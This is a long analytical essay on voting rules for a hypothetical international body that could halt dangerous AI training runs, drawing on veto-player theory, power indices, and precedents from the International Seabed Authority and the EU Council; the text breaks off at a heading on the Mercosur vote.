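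In a study of European labour legislation, Tsebelis found that countries with more veto players passed fewer significant laws. The relationship was clearest under coalitions that needed every member party's votes. American evidence seems to fit this pattern less well. David Mayhew found that about as many significant laws passed when different parties controlled the presidency and Congress as when one party controlled both.

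Tsebelis attributes this to the Senate, where 60 of the 100 members must vote to end a filibuster, a tactic for delaying a vote indefinitely. The minority party had held at least 40 seats since 1979, so important laws needed some support from both parties even under united control. Tsebelis offered this explanation after the finding, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. But it fits Example 1, where the 85% compute quota meant that the state tally almost never changed the outcome.

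### The case for a second majority

Tsebelis takes no side on whether policy should be hard to change, since the answer depends on whether one likes the current policy. Other theorists of two-house legislatures do take sides.

One benefit of a second house is protection against minorities that trade votes. In *The Bicameral Legislature*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) argue that a second house makes decisions harder to reach and is worth having only if it represents people on a different basis from the first. They illustrate the benefit with 39,601 voters in a 199-by-199 square, where each row elects a member of one house and each column elects a member of the other.

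A coalition needs 100 voters in each of 100 rows to control one house, which is 10,000 voters or about a quarter of the electorate. The same 10,000 could control both houses if they also made up majorities in 100 columns. But any of them could then demand more, because replacing that voter would mean replacing a whole row or column of supporters. Assembling two groups of 10,000 that overlap only by chance is easier. The overlap would be about 2,500 voters, so the two groups together would contain 17,500, about 7/16 of the electorate.

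A single house could require equally broad support with a 7/8 quota, but this would also block measures that most people want and nobody feels especially strongly about. With two houses, such measures usually pass both. Grofman and colleagues calculate that a vote-trading coalition would need half of the electorate if each house had a quota slightly above 58%.

An AI body has no electoral districts, so these fractions do not apply to it. The argument about vote trading partly applies, because the state majority in Example 1 stops A from passing rules that suit its own companies without offering other governments anything.

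The other reason for a second majority is that a body using only one may never settle on a policy when the options differ in several ways. Suppose three states choose among three packages of compute limits and inspections, X, Y and Z. The first state ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so a majority always wants to replace whatever the body has chosen. If the first state held most of the compute and a proposal needed a majority of both states and compute, the other two could not replace X without the first state, which ranks X highest.

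*The Core of the Constitution* (Hammond and Miller, 1987) shows that two houses and a presidential veto tend to create stable policies, while the legislature's power to override the veto tends to undermine them. Grofman and colleagues explain that, with two houses, each house alone may prefer some alternative to the current policy, but no alternative has a majority in both. This is more likely when the houses want different things. James Madison argued in 1788 that harmful coalitions become less likely as the two houses become less alike.

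William Riker defended second houses on similar grounds. In the version of his argument that Tsebelis criticises, a second house doesn't change the result when policy varies along a single scale, but it delays a choice among policies that vary on several scales until the houses agree. The seven-state case contradicts the first claim, because the second majority matters whenever the medians differ. Tsebelis also objects that the houses could reach many different agreements, so delay doesn't lead them to a particular one. *Constitutional stability* defends a weaker version of Riker's view, in which majorities can still shift but institutions limit how far the results can move.

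### The case against

Przeworski (2009), in *Neutrality, Supermajority, and Its Institutional Implementations*, rejects Buchanan and Tullock's argument for a second house. He thinks that if electoral districts let a quarter of the voters control a legislature, the simplest remedy is proportional representation, and that a second house is a concealed supermajority rule.

Przeworski imagines dividing an assembly's members between two houses of equal size. If a motion's supporters are split evenly, a bare majority of all members is enough to pass it in both houses. If 60% of its supporters end up in one house, the motion needs the support of 62.5% of all members to pass in the other. A split of 62.5% to 37.5% raises the requirement to two thirds.

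Przeworski's main objection is that requiring a second majority protects every existing policy, good or bad, and so mostly benefits people who already have property and power. He prefers explicit rules for which decisions need more than a simple majority. He cites evidence that countries with one house and no outside veto are no more prone than others to violate rights or make capricious policy.

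The objection applies strongly to an AI body, where a double majority would make it harder to restrict training at first and harder to lift any halt afterwards. A treaty that followed Przeworski's advice would list the decisions that need both majorities and require only one for the rest.

A group that loses its formal veto may still be able to obstruct decisions. Tsebelis and Jeannette Money found that the British House of Lords, which can delay laws but not veto them, could defeat a bill by delaying it until an election. A chamber that could only delay a halt order would have a similar power if the training run finished before the delay ended.

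Gridlock can also shift decisions to officials. Tsebelis argues that courts can interpret a law freely as long as the veto players could not agree to overrule them. In the seven-state case where A wants 6, a director with authority to interpret the halt rule could enforce it as if it were 4 or 6, and the members could not agree to correct either reading. Some governments might welcome this flexibility, but neither majority would have chosen the policy.

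### Does a second majority help small states in a bargain?

Founders often offer small states an equal vote in one house to persuade them to join a federation. It is less clear whether this gives them more of what the federation distributes. *Bargaining in Bicameral Legislatures* (Ansolabehere, Snyder and Ting, 2002) models two houses dividing a dollar. The lower house represents districts of equal population, and each state has one seat in the upper house. A randomly chosen lower-house member proposes a division. If either house rejects it, the game starts again with another proposer.

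They find that every district expects the same amount of benefits, so small states gain nothing from their extra votes in the upper house. A proposer can choose the cheapest majority of districts so that it also supplies a majority of states, and doesn't have to pay for more votes in the upper house. Small states do gain if the upper house requires a supermajority, if it writes the proposals, or if a proposer can't divide the benefits among districts.

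Parameswaran (2018), in *Bargaining and Bicameralism*, finds that a second house can even harm small states. Lower-house members from the same large state may have little reason to cooperate. But if senators can make proposals too, they seek money for their whole state, and their proposals unite its delegation. A large delegation then needs fewer votes from other states and can keep more of the money.

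Neither result transfers directly to a body of governments, because a state would cast all its compute votes together, but the dollar game does. Suppose the seven states in Example 1 divide the benefits of an agreement, and each is equally likely to make the proposal. If delay doesn't make the benefits worth less to any state, A expects to receive everything, even when a proposal also needs a majority of states. A must be part of every agreement and can wait, while the other states compete for the three remaining places in the majority.

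Delay usually does cost something. The table shows the expected shares if each rejected proposal destroys a tenth of the benefits.

| Rule in Example 1 | A | Each other state |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of the compute | 62.5% | 6.3% |
| Both majorities, four of seven states | 48% | 8.7% |
| Both majorities, five of seven states | 40% | 10% |
| Four of seven states only | 14.3% | 14.3% |

Adding a state majority to a compute majority therefore gives each small state somewhat more, and raising the state quota gives it more still, but the higher quota also widens the gridlock interval from 4–6 to 3–6. In the table, all seven states are equally likely to write the proposal. If A always wrote it, A would need to give the other states much less, so small states negotiating a treaty should care about who can put motions to a vote as well as the quotas.

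## What does a separate expert chamber add, and who prevails if the chambers disagree?

So far the second majority has come from the same states, with their votes weighted by compute. A panel of experts would cast its own votes. The usual argument for such a panel is that experts judge technical evidence better than diplomats do. How much that improves the body's decisions depends on what happens when the experts and the states disagree.

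### Seven experts and seven states

Suppose a halt needs votes from at least four of seven states and four of seven experts, and everyone votes yes or no at random. Each chamber passes the proposal in half of its 128 voting patterns, and nobody votes in both, so the body's power to act is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

The expert chamber also halves a state's chance of casting the deciding vote. Under a plain majority of seven states, that chance is 20/64, or 31%. With the expert chamber, a state's vote matters only if the experts also approve, so the chance falls to 16%. But the state's power to prevent action stays at 0.31, because its departure would defeat 1,280 (20 × 64) of the 4,096 (64 × 64) winning coalitions, the same share as before. Unlike the compute tally in Example 1, the expert chamber doesn't lower this figure for the small states.

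Adding the seven experts to Example 1's double majority of states and compute would cut the body's power to act from 0.33 to 0.16. These figures treat the experts' preferences as unknown. If the experts' preferences usually fall between those of the existing veto players, Tsebelis's absorption argument implies that the experts would add little or no gridlock.

Felsenthal and Machover, with William Zwicker, proposed a test for power indices called the bicameral postulate. If two chambers share no members, joining them should not change the ratio between the powers of any two members of the same chamber. A good index therefore shouldn't show one state gaining power relative to another when a separate expert chamber is added.

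The Penrose–Banzhaf measure passes the test because adding the expert chamber reduces every state's chance of being decisive by the same proportion. Of the indices known when the test was proposed, it was the only one that passed. The Shapley–Shubik index fails. In Example 1 it gives A 4/7 of the power and each other state 1/14, a ratio of 8 to 1. Suppose the treaty also requires the consent of one independent director, in effect a one-member chamber. The index then gives A and the director 11/28 each and every other state 1/28, so the ratio between A and another state rises to 11 to 1. In some bodies, adding a second chamber even reverses the order in which the index ranks two members' power.

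The choice of index depends on what the body does. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure describes influence over the result, so it suits decisions such as whether to halt a training run. The Shapley–Shubik index is better suited to dividing a prize among the winners, where a new veto player could weaken the small states more than A. In *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, Abizadeh and Vetta (2022) test measures on rules with blockers (voters who can veto). The Shapley–Shubik index fails their test for adding a blocker. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure passes that test but fails four others that they consider reasonable. They prefer a newer measure that also gives partial credit to a voter who helped to produce a result without being decisive.

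### Telling dangerous models from harmless ones

Whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold is a question of fact, so random votes describe a chamber's decision on it poorly. The chamber can err by missing a real crossing or by raising a false alarm.

Suppose each chamber recognises 90% of real crossings and wrongly flags 10% of models that have not crossed, and that the chambers err independently. If both must find a crossing before the body orders a halt, the body catches 81% of real crossings (0.9 × 0.9) and halts 1% of models that have not crossed (0.1 × 0.1). If either chamber's finding is enough, the body catches 99% of real crossings (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) but halts 19% of models that have not crossed (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

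The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied the same trade-off in the 1980s for organisations that choose projects. In what they called a hierarchy, a project must win approval at every level, while in a polyarchy any one unit can accept it. Hierarchies accept fewer bad projects than polyarchies but also reject more good ones. Which is better depends on how common bad projects are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

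For AI models, the two voting rules give different results only when the chambers disagree. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models tested have crossed the danger threshold. The chambers disagree about 180 of the 1,000, and only 18 of those are dangerous. Requiring both chambers to agree before halting a model lets all 180 continue, while allowing either chamber to halt a model stops all 180. Allowing either to do so is therefore better only if missing one dangerous model is worse than halting nine harmless ones. If only one model in 100 were dangerous, missing one would have to be worse than halting 99 harmless ones.

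When the chambers are equally accurate, a disagreement between them doesn't change the chance that the model is dangerous. Each chamber finds danger in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, so a finding of danger multiplies the odds by nine and a finding of no danger divides them by nine. The two findings cancel out, leaving the chance at one in ten, where it was before anyone tested the model. A rule for settling disagreements therefore depends on a judgement about which mistake is worse, missing a dangerous model or flagging a harmless one.

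If one chamber is more accurate than the other, their disagreement is informative. Suppose the states catch only 70% of crossings and raise false alarms about 30% of harmless models. The chance of a crossing is then 30% if only the experts find danger, and 3% if only the states do. This supports giving the experts' finding more weight than the states', but not ignoring the states.

### When both chambers make the same mistake

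If seven experts were each right 90% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right 99.7% of the time. So if a panel of good experts is wrong one time in ten, its members are probably making the same mistakes. They may all have read the same test report from the developer, or used a test that cannot detect a dangerous ability. States that relied on the same report would repeat the error.

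If the states simply copied the experts, a second chamber would change nothing. Both rules would catch 90% of real crossings and halt 10% of harmless models. If the states copied the experts half of the time and judged independently the rest of the time, the results would be in between:

| Chambers' mistakes | Both must agree: crossings caught | Both must agree: false alarms | Either is enough: crossings caught | Either is enough: false alarms |
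|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81% | 1% | 99% | 19% |
| States copy experts half of the time | 85.5% | 5.5% | 94.5% | 14.5% |
| States always copy experts | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

An expert chamber adds more by having its own evidence than by having separate voters. A treaty that gave the experts their own access to models would therefore improve their second opinion more than one that gave them more seats.

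States can also remove the difference between the chambers by choosing the experts. If each of the seven states appointed one expert and told that expert how to vote, the panel would only repeat the states' votes. If the states elected the whole panel by majority vote, any four could fill all seven seats. The panel would then reflect that majority's views, and could block a later majority until the panel's term ended.

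At the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, a Council of states elects the 41 members of the expert body, the Legal and Technical Commission. When two members, from Namibia and South Korea, resigned in 2026, the Council replaced them with nominees from the same countries, according to IISD's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

### Three ways to settle a disagreement

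A body with seven experts and seven states could combine their votes on a halt in at least three ways:

- Both chambers must agree. Any four experts or any four states can stop a halt.
- Either chamber is enough. Stopping a halt takes four experts and four states together.
- The experts' finding stands unless five of the seven states vote to overturn it. Any four experts can stop a halt, and so can any five states. Any three states can protect a halt that the experts have found necessary.

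The table compares these rules with a panel that decides alone. It assumes 100 dangerous models and 900 harmless ones. Each state judges correctly about 72% of the time, independently of everyone else, so a majority of the seven is right 90% of the time. The last column assumes instead that three of the states host developers and vote against every halt.

| Rule | Power to act | Dangerous models halted | Harmless models halted | Dangerous models halted if three states always object |
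|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 0.50 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Both must agree | 0.25 | 81 | 9 | 24 |
| Either is enough | 0.75 | 99 | 171 | 93 |
| Finding stands unless five states overturn it | 0.39 | 88 | 27 | 62 |

When the states vote on the evidence, letting them overturn the experts removes most of the experts' false alarms and very few of their correct findings. This rule is the best of the four if missing a dangerous model is about three to 13 times as bad as halting a harmless one. Requiring both chambers to agree is better below that range, and letting either chamber decide is better above it.

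Three states that always object do much more damage when both chambers must agree, because the other four states must then all vote yes. Under that rule, the body catches only 24 of the 100 dangerous models. If the states instead need five votes to overturn the experts, the three objectors must persuade two others that a correct finding is wrong.

The number of states needed to overturn a finding largely determines which chamber prevails. If a bare majority of states can overturn it, the rule is the same as requiring both chambers to agree, provided nobody abstains. If all seven states must agree to overturn it, the experts in effect decide alone. At the other extreme, under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body's decisions stand unless the United States or China vetoes them.

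### Who benefits if nothing happens

The effect of requiring both chambers to agree depends on what the treaty says they must agree to. If training may continue unless both order a halt, a dangerous run continues when either chamber fails to see the danger. If every large run needs advance approval from both, either chamber can stop it, so a dangerous run starts only when both fail to see the danger. On the same 90% and 10% figures, the first arrangement stops 81% of dangerous runs and the second stops 99%.

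If an expert panel had to approve both imposing a halt and lifting it, its veto would protect developers before the halt and cautious states after it, whatever its members thought of either group.

Lifting a halt needs its own calculation because the body would probably review a halt many times. Suppose the chambers review a dangerous model each year with the same accuracy as before. If both must agree to lift the halt, they wrongly lift it in 1% of reviews. If either can lift it, they do so in 19%. Over ten reviews with independent mistakes, the chance of wrongly lifting the halt at least once is 10% under the first rule and 88% under the second. Real reviews would share evidence, so their mistakes wouldn't be independent, but a low quota for resuming still gives developers repeated chances to benefit from a mistake.

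Requiring both chambers to approve lifting a halt does relatively little harm if the halt was needless, because they would agree to lift it at the first review in 81% of cases. This supports making it easier to halt than to resume, as long as the experts change their minds when the evidence changes. That rule would work badly if the panel could not collect new evidence on a model that nobody may train further.

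A deadline also shifts power to the experts. If a treaty makes an expert finding take effect unless the states reject it within 60 days, states that want to overturn it must win the vote and get it held in time. Shipping treaties use a similar device called tacit acceptance.

### Four chambers of states and a commission of experts

The Seabed Authority combines several of these rules, and its approval procedure is the closest existing precedent for an expert finding that states can overturn only by large majorities. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea established the Authority, and states later rewrote its voting rules in the *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994), available from the Centre for International Law.

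The Council has 36 seats. Four go to major consumers or importers of the minerals found on the seabed, four to the states that have invested most in seabed mining, and four to major exporters of the same minerals from land. Each of these three groups is a chamber. Another six seats go to developing states with special interests, such as island or landlocked states, and the remaining 18 give each region a fair share. The developing states in these last two groups together form the fourth chamber. Developed states that hold regional seats vote in the Council but don't belong to any chamber.

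The Council first tries to reach consensus. If that fails, a substantive decision needs two thirds of the members present and voting, and no chamber may have a majority against it. But if the Commission has recommended a mining or exploration plan, the Council must approve it unless two thirds of the members, including a majority in every chamber, vote to disapprove. If the Council does nothing, the plan counts as approved after a set period, normally 60 days.

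If the Commission recommends rejecting a plan, or makes no recommendation, the Council can still approve it under the ordinary rule. Formally, the experts' disapproval therefore only removes the special protection that makes their approval very hard to overturn.

The table assumes that all 36 members vote, and the last column also assumes that they vote at random.

| Decision | Votes needed | Smallest group that can stop it | Chance of passing |
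|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds without chambers, for comparison | 24 of 36 | Any 13 states | 3.3% |
| Ordinary substantive decision | 24 of 36, with no chamber majority against | Three states in one four-member chamber | 2.5% |
| Rejecting a plan that the Commission recommended | 24 of 36, with a majority in every chamber | Two states in one four-member chamber | 0.7% |

In a four-member chamber, three states are needed to block an ordinary decision but only two to block the rejection of a recommended plan, because the rules are worded differently. An ordinary decision fails if a majority of a chamber opposes it, so a two-two split does not block it. A vote to reject a recommended plan needs a majority in each chamber, so the same split defeats it. Forethought's note on voting structures misses this difference and describes all four blocs as having to vote in favour.

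In principle, 21 of the 41 experts and two states could get a mining plan approved even if the other 34 Council members wanted to reject it. Without the Commission's recommendation, the same plan would need the support of 24 Council members. If Council members voted at random, the plan's chance of approval would be about 2.5% without the recommendation and more than 99% with it.

A briefing by the Pew Charitable Trusts (2023), an American non-profit, also counts two abstentions as enough to save a plan. That seems wrong, because the treaty counts only members who are present and voting. If two members of a four-member chamber abstain and the other two vote to reject, the chamber has voted unanimously to reject. Abstentions can still matter, because if two members abstain and the other two split their votes, a single state saves the plan. Absences have the same effect, and IISD reports that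 only 33 of the 36 members attended the Council in July 2026.

Who sits in the small chambers therefore matters a lot. France, Germany and South Korea won three of the four seats in the investors' chamber for the four years from January 2027, although France and Germany will each give up their seat to the Netherlands for one year. Those three together could block any ordinary decision, and any two of them could prevent the rejection of a plan the experts had recommended. If an AI body copied this system with a chamber for the four states with the most compute, two of them could uphold the experts' approval of a training run even if every other member objected. If the special rule protected halts instead of approvals, two cautious states in any small chamber could keep a halt in force.

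### Why states gave the experts so much power

The rule was meant to reassure states whose companies wanted to mine. These states feared that a political majority on the Council would refuse qualified applicants. Pew Charitable Trusts quotes a note from the 1992 consultations, according to which the procedure should ensure access for applicants whom the Commission found qualified under the Authority's rules. The Council would write the rules, the Commission would apply them, and the Council would find it hard to reject a result it disliked.

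The design did not persuade the United States to join. The consumers' chamber reserves a seat for the United States, if it wants one, as the country that had the largest economy when the Convention came into force. In July 2026 Italy was still promising to give up its seat if the United States joined. Forethought tentatively suggests that the United States stayed out because the Authority would not accept weighted voting. Even with a seat, the United States would need two other members of its chamber to block an ordinary decision, and one other to save a recommended mining plan from rejection.

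The arrangement came under strain because the Authority has regulations for exploration but still has none for its experts to apply to commercial mining. Under the 1994 Agreement, a state whose company intends to apply can ask the Council to complete the regulations within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must consider the application and provisionally approve it based on the treaty's general principles. By 2023 a member state had used this procedure and said it would sponsor an application after July of that year.

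Several governments worried that the Commission would recommend approval and that two states could then force the plan through. Germany and the Netherlands proposed that the Council instruct the Commission to report on any such application without recommending approval or disapproval. The special rule would then not apply, and the plan would need the ordinary two-thirds majority. Australia, China, Japan, Norway and others objected to departing from the usual procedure, and China and Norway cited the Commission's independence.

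Pew Charitable Trusts, which supported the proposal, replied that the Convention doesn't make the Commission independent. The Convention explicitly requires auditors and the judges of its tribunal to be independent, but it describes the Commission as an organ of the Council and lets the Council direct its work. Pew also argued that without regulations the experts would have to invent the criteria and then bind the Council to the result. This objection seems fair, because the case for deferring to experts is much weaker if they choose the standards themselves instead of applying ones that others have agreed on.

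In March 2023 the Council decided by consensus that commercial mining should not take place without regulations and that the Commission was not obliged to recommend approval or disapproval, though the Council did not forbid a recommendation. An AI treaty could leave the same gap if it required experts to certify a model as safe before members had agreed on safety tests. Anyone who can tell the experts not to issue a finding can also avoid the rule that makes their findings hard to overturn.

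### The test in 2025 and 2026

No mining plan has yet gone through the procedure, so the evidence so far comes from exploration contracts, where much less is at stake. JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* (2026) reported that the Council's March session approved no exploitation and left the mining regulations unfinished. They were still unfinished in July, when 46 countries supported a moratorium or a precautionary pause.

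In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up seabed mining under American law, including in international waters. The Metals Company, which holds exploration contracts with the Authority through two subsidiaries, then applied for American permits covering many of the same areas. According to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026), this led the Authority to open an inquiry in July 2025 into whether the company was still meeting its obligations. The Council assigned the inquiry to the Commission.

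In January 2026 the Authority's Secretary-General also asked 21 contractors to report anything that might put them in breach. None reported anything. IISD says two contractors called the request unlawful because the Commission already had a process for monitoring compliance. The two were using the experts' role to defend themselves against the states.

The two subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining, then sued the Authority in the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the Convention's tribunal. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes the cases as the first contentious proceedings brought there. On 18 July 2026 the court ordered the Authority to give the companies information about the inquiry's origins, and told both sides not to aggravate the dispute. It has not yet decided whether the inquiry was lawful.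 An expert chamber's findings can thus be challenged in court as well as put to a vote of states, and an AI developer facing a halt would have an even stronger reason to sue.

Meanwhile, Nauru Ocean Resources' contract was about to expire. The Commission recommended a five-year extension in the International Seabed Authority's *Application for extension of the contract for exploration for polymetallic nodules* (2026), dated 10 July. It concluded that the company had tried in good faith to meet its obligations but could not finish preparing to mine, for reasons beyond its control. The International Seabed Authority (2026) approved the extension on 20 July, two days after the court's orders.

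The same experts found that the company had acted in good faith under its contract while they were still investigating whether it had broken its obligations. Greenpeace questioned the finding because data collected under the Authority's contract had gone into the parent company's American applications. France, Germany and several other states accepted the extension but insisted that it not prejudge the inquiry. The African Group, which speaks for the African members, took a similar position.

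The Council approved two other extensions the same day, for a German research institute and a Chinese state association, again as the Commission had recommended. It had approved six in March, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *The Council of the International Seabed Authority Advances Negotiations*. These nine approvals don't show that the rule against overturning the experts compelled the Council to approve, because the Nauru decision cites a different provision, which says that the Authority must extend a contract if the contractor meets the good-faith test. Once the experts had answered the factual question, the Council had little left to decide.

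Delegates could have disputed the experts' answer, but none is reported to have forced a vote. In an AI body too, the answer to a narrow question can settle a broad one. If a treaty made a restart automatic once experts found that a developer had followed the agreed safety tests, states with broader concerns about that developer might have no decision left to make.

The Council has kept the inquiry going. The International Seabed Authority's *Decision of the Council relating to the reports of the Chair* (2026) reaffirms the inquiry's importance and notes the court's orders. The Council also asked the Commission to give the companies, by the end of the 2027 session, the information they were owed.

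The states control the Commission's resources as well as its membership. At the same session its chair asked for more administrative and technical help, and many governments supported the request. The voluntary fund that helps members from developing countries attend the Commission was repeatedly overdrawn. The Commission votes by a majority of those present, so a shortage of travel money can change its decisions by keeping members away.

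None of these votes covers the American applications. The United States told the July session that it had received applications but approved none. If it approves them, The Metals Company could mine without the consent of the Commission, the Council or any of the four chambers. Many of the Authority's members say this would break international law, but they couldn't agree in July whether to ask the tribunal for its opinion.

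## What does the EU Council show about double majorities?

The Council of the European Union counts each state's vote twice, as in Examples 1 and 2, but the second count is weighted by population instead of compute. It has used this rule since November 2014, so there is a record of how governments behave under a double majority.

### The rule and its four-member clause

A proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, passes by qualified majority if at least 55% of the member states vote for it and those states have at least 65% of the EU's population. With 27 members, 55% means 15 states. Fewer than four states cannot block a proposal, however many people they represent. When the Council acts without a proposal from the Commission or the EU's foreign minister, the state quota rises to 72%, or 20 states. The Council decides about 80% of its legislative work by qualified majority,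 according to the Council of the European Union's *Voting system*. Some sensitive matters need unanimity.

Without the four-member clause, any group of states with more than 35% of the population could block a proposal, and three large states can reach that share. Kurz and Napel (2015), in *Dimension of the Lisbon Voting Rules in the EU Council*, describe the clause as preventing three of the "Big Four" (Germany, France, the UK and Italy) from vetoing a proposal. Kirsch and colleagues found that the clause changed the result for only 10 coalitions in the 28-member Council, each made up of the 25 states left when three large ones vote no. Of the 268,435,456 possible coalitions, 30,340,718 could pass a proposal.

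The clause changes the result for only ten coalitions in 268 million, but a clause of this kind can have a large effect. If the treaty in Example 1 required a blocking minority to include at least two states, the result would change in only one of the 128 voting patterns, the one in which only A votes no, but A would lose its veto.

The clause has also mattered more since the UK left. *An upper bound on the dimension of the voting system* (Chen, Cheung and Ng, 2019) lists 2018 populations, and by those figures 20 groups of three among the remaining 27 states have more than 35% of the population. Without the clause, Germany and France could block a proposal with any one of 13 other states, the smallest being Bulgaria.

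### Easier to act, harder to block

The current rule replaced the Treaty of Nice rule, which set three tests. With 25 member states, a proposal needed 232 of 321 weighted votes, a majority of states, and states representing 62% of the population. *Voting in the European Union* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2004) reports that a coalition with enough weighted votes almost never failed the other two tests, so in practice the Nice rule was close to a single weighted vote with a 72% quota.

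*Analysis of QM Rule Adopted by the Council of the European Union* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2007) compared the Nice rule with the current rule for the 27 members at the time, which included the UK but not Croatia. The power to act was 0.020 under Nice and 0.129 under the current rule. According to Życzkowski and Słomczyński, an earlier draft of the current rule, with quotas of 50% and 60%, would have scored 0.225 in a Council of 25.

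The table compares four states. The chance of deciding is the Penrose–Banzhaf measure.

| State | Share of population | Power to prevent, Nice | Power to prevent, current rule | Chance of deciding, Nice | Chance of deciding, current rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 16.7% | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.033 | 0.200 |
| Poland | 7.7% | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.031 | 0.098 |
| Hungary | 2.0% | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.015 | 0.047 |
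| Malta | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.004 | 0.027 |

Every state became at least three times as likely to cast the deciding vote, because far more proposals could now pass. But every state except Malta lost some power to prevent action, and Poland lost half. Felsenthal and Machover think that governments care much more about blocking proposals than about passing them. This helps explain why Poland and Spain, which had 27 weighted votes each under Nice against Germany's 29, had the most to lose. A summit in Brussels failed, mainly over the distribution of votes, before governments agreed on the current rule.

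The power to act is a poor guide to how often the Council rejects proposals. Felsenthal and Machover warn against taking it literally, because governments bargain over a text until its approval is nearly certain and only then vote. They interpret the low figure for the Nice rules as a sign that bargaining would be long and difficult. *Is the double majority really double*, a paper published by the Elcano Royal Institute, argues that critics greatly exaggerated how ineffective the Nice rules were.

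### What each tally gives to large and small states

Kirsch and colleagues calculated each state's share of the total voting power after the UK's departure. A state's share is its Penrose–Banzhaf measure divided by the sum for all members. If only the number of states counted, each of the 27 would have 3.7%.

| State | Population tally only | State tally only | Both tallies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.2% | 3.7% | 11.9% |
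| Poland | 9.2% | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| Austria | 1.9% | 3.7% | 2.7% |
| Malta | 0.1% | 3.7% | 1.7% |

Malta gets nearly all of its voting power from the count of member states. Germany has about two thirds of the share of voting power it would have if only population counted.

Whether this is fair depends on the standard. Lionel Penrose argued that a state's power should be proportional to the square root of its population. One citizen's chance of deciding a national vote falls with the square root of the population, so this allocation would give every citizen in the union the same influence. Felsenthal and Machover found that, by this test, the current rule gives too much power to the four largest and seven smallest states. Malta has 139% more than its fair share, while Greece and Portugal have 17% less. Penrose warned in 1952 that requiring one vote by population and another by state would tend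 to favour large countries.

The square-root argument is based on citizens, so it can't be used to allocate votes by compute. But the same pattern would probably recur. States with a few per cent of the compute would gain little from the compute tally and no more than any other state from the state tally, so they would do better under a graduated scale of votes like the one agreed at Nice.

### Why the smallest states lost out from Brexit

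A member's departure can reduce some of the remaining members' shares of power. Kirsch and colleagues found that when the UK left, the eight smallest states' shares fell, while Poland's rose by 29% and Germany's by 17%. Rounding is part of the explanation.

Before the UK left, 55% of 28 members was 15.4, so a proposal needed the support of 16 states. Afterwards, 55% of 27 was 14.85, so it needed 15. The share of members needed fell from 57.1% to 55.6%, while the population quota stayed at 65%.

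A very small state almost never changes the result of the population tally. Its vote matters when a proposal is exactly one state short and the other supporters already have enough people. When the Council went from 28 members to 27, the chance of being exactly one state short rose from 13.0% to 14.4%, assuming the other states vote at random. But 15 states out of 27 are less likely to contain 65% of the population than 16 out of 28, so the population condition became harder to meet. For Malta, the two effects nearly cancelled out. Larger states became more likely to be decisive, because proposals were now more often close to failing on population. The total power of all members rose by about 5%, so Malta's share of it fell from 1.79% to 1.71%.

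Kirsch and colleagues tested the explanation by keeping the requirement at 16 states after the UK's departure. Malta's share then rises by 24% and Germany's falls by 3%. The size of the effect also depends on the index, because only the four smallest states lose under the Shapley–Shubik index.

If the EU admits a new member, the requirement will go back to 16 states, and some power will move back from large states to small ones. Rounding up to a whole number of states has a larger effect in a smaller body, where a 55% quota means four of seven states (57%), five of eight (63%) or five of nine (56%). A treaty for a small AI body would be more predictable if it listed the required number of states for each membership size.

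### At least seven weighted tallies

The Council's voting rule has two quotas and one exception, but Kurz and Napel proved that its dimension, the smallest number of weighted tallies needed to reproduce it, is at least seven.

Kurz and Napel's proof uses the kind of trade that ruled out a single weighted vote in Example 2. Two losing coalitions of 23 or 24 states, each with less than 65% of the population, can sometimes exchange members so that both win. One gains small states until it has 25 members and wins under the four-member clause, while the other gains large states and wins on population. No single weighted tally can reject both original coalitions and pass both new ones. They found seven losing coalitions, any two of which can make such a trade, so each of the seven must be rejected by a different tally.

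Earlier work showed only that 13,368 weighted tallies, all of which a proposal must pass, would be enough to reproduce the Council's voting rule. Chen and colleagues cut this to 25 for the Council with the UK, but for the Council without it they could only place the minimum between 8 and 1,362. Three weighted tallies are enough if they can be combined with "or" as well as "and".

Dropping the clause barely changes some measures of power but clearly changes others. Kurz and Napel added up the changes in all members' shares and got about one millionth for the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, 0.005 for the Shapley–Shubik index and 0.167 for the nucleolus, a way of dividing a prize that keeps the least satisfied coalition as satisfied as possible. The Shapley–Shubik total is larger than the Penrose–Banzhaf total because the Shapley–Shubik index treats every size of coalition as equally likely. Only 3,276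 coalitions of 25 states are possible, so the ten that the clause affects are a noticeable fraction. A drafter who checked a clause against only one index could therefore think it harmless and miss a shift in another.

### How the Council votes in practice

Governments in the Council usually look for a consensus even when a majority would be enough. The Berlin research institute SWP (2024) analysed the public votes since 2010 and found that larger groups of states are almost never outvoted. Hungary and Poland lose votes more often than others, though slightly less often than the UK did before it left.

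Open disagreement has become more common. According to EU Matrix's *EU Council consensus now below pre-Brexit levels*, members adopted over 70% of decisions unanimously between 2020 and 2022, during the pandemic and the start of the war in Ukraine, but that share has since fallen below 60%. EU Matrix's *EU Council* (2026) finds that a few governments account for much of the dissent and that Hungary is the clear outlier.

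There seems to be no published count of how often the population quota stops a proposal. Voting records could hardly provide one, because a proposal without enough support usually goes back to the negotiators before a vote. The SWP's *EU Council Monitor* covers votes that the Council has made public.

The population requirement seems to be a real obstacle. In the 28-member Council, about 76.7 million voting patterns had at least 16 states in favour, but only 30.3 million of them passed. If governments had voted at random, about three fifths of the proposals with enough states would have failed because those states had too small a share of the population.

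### The Mercosur vote

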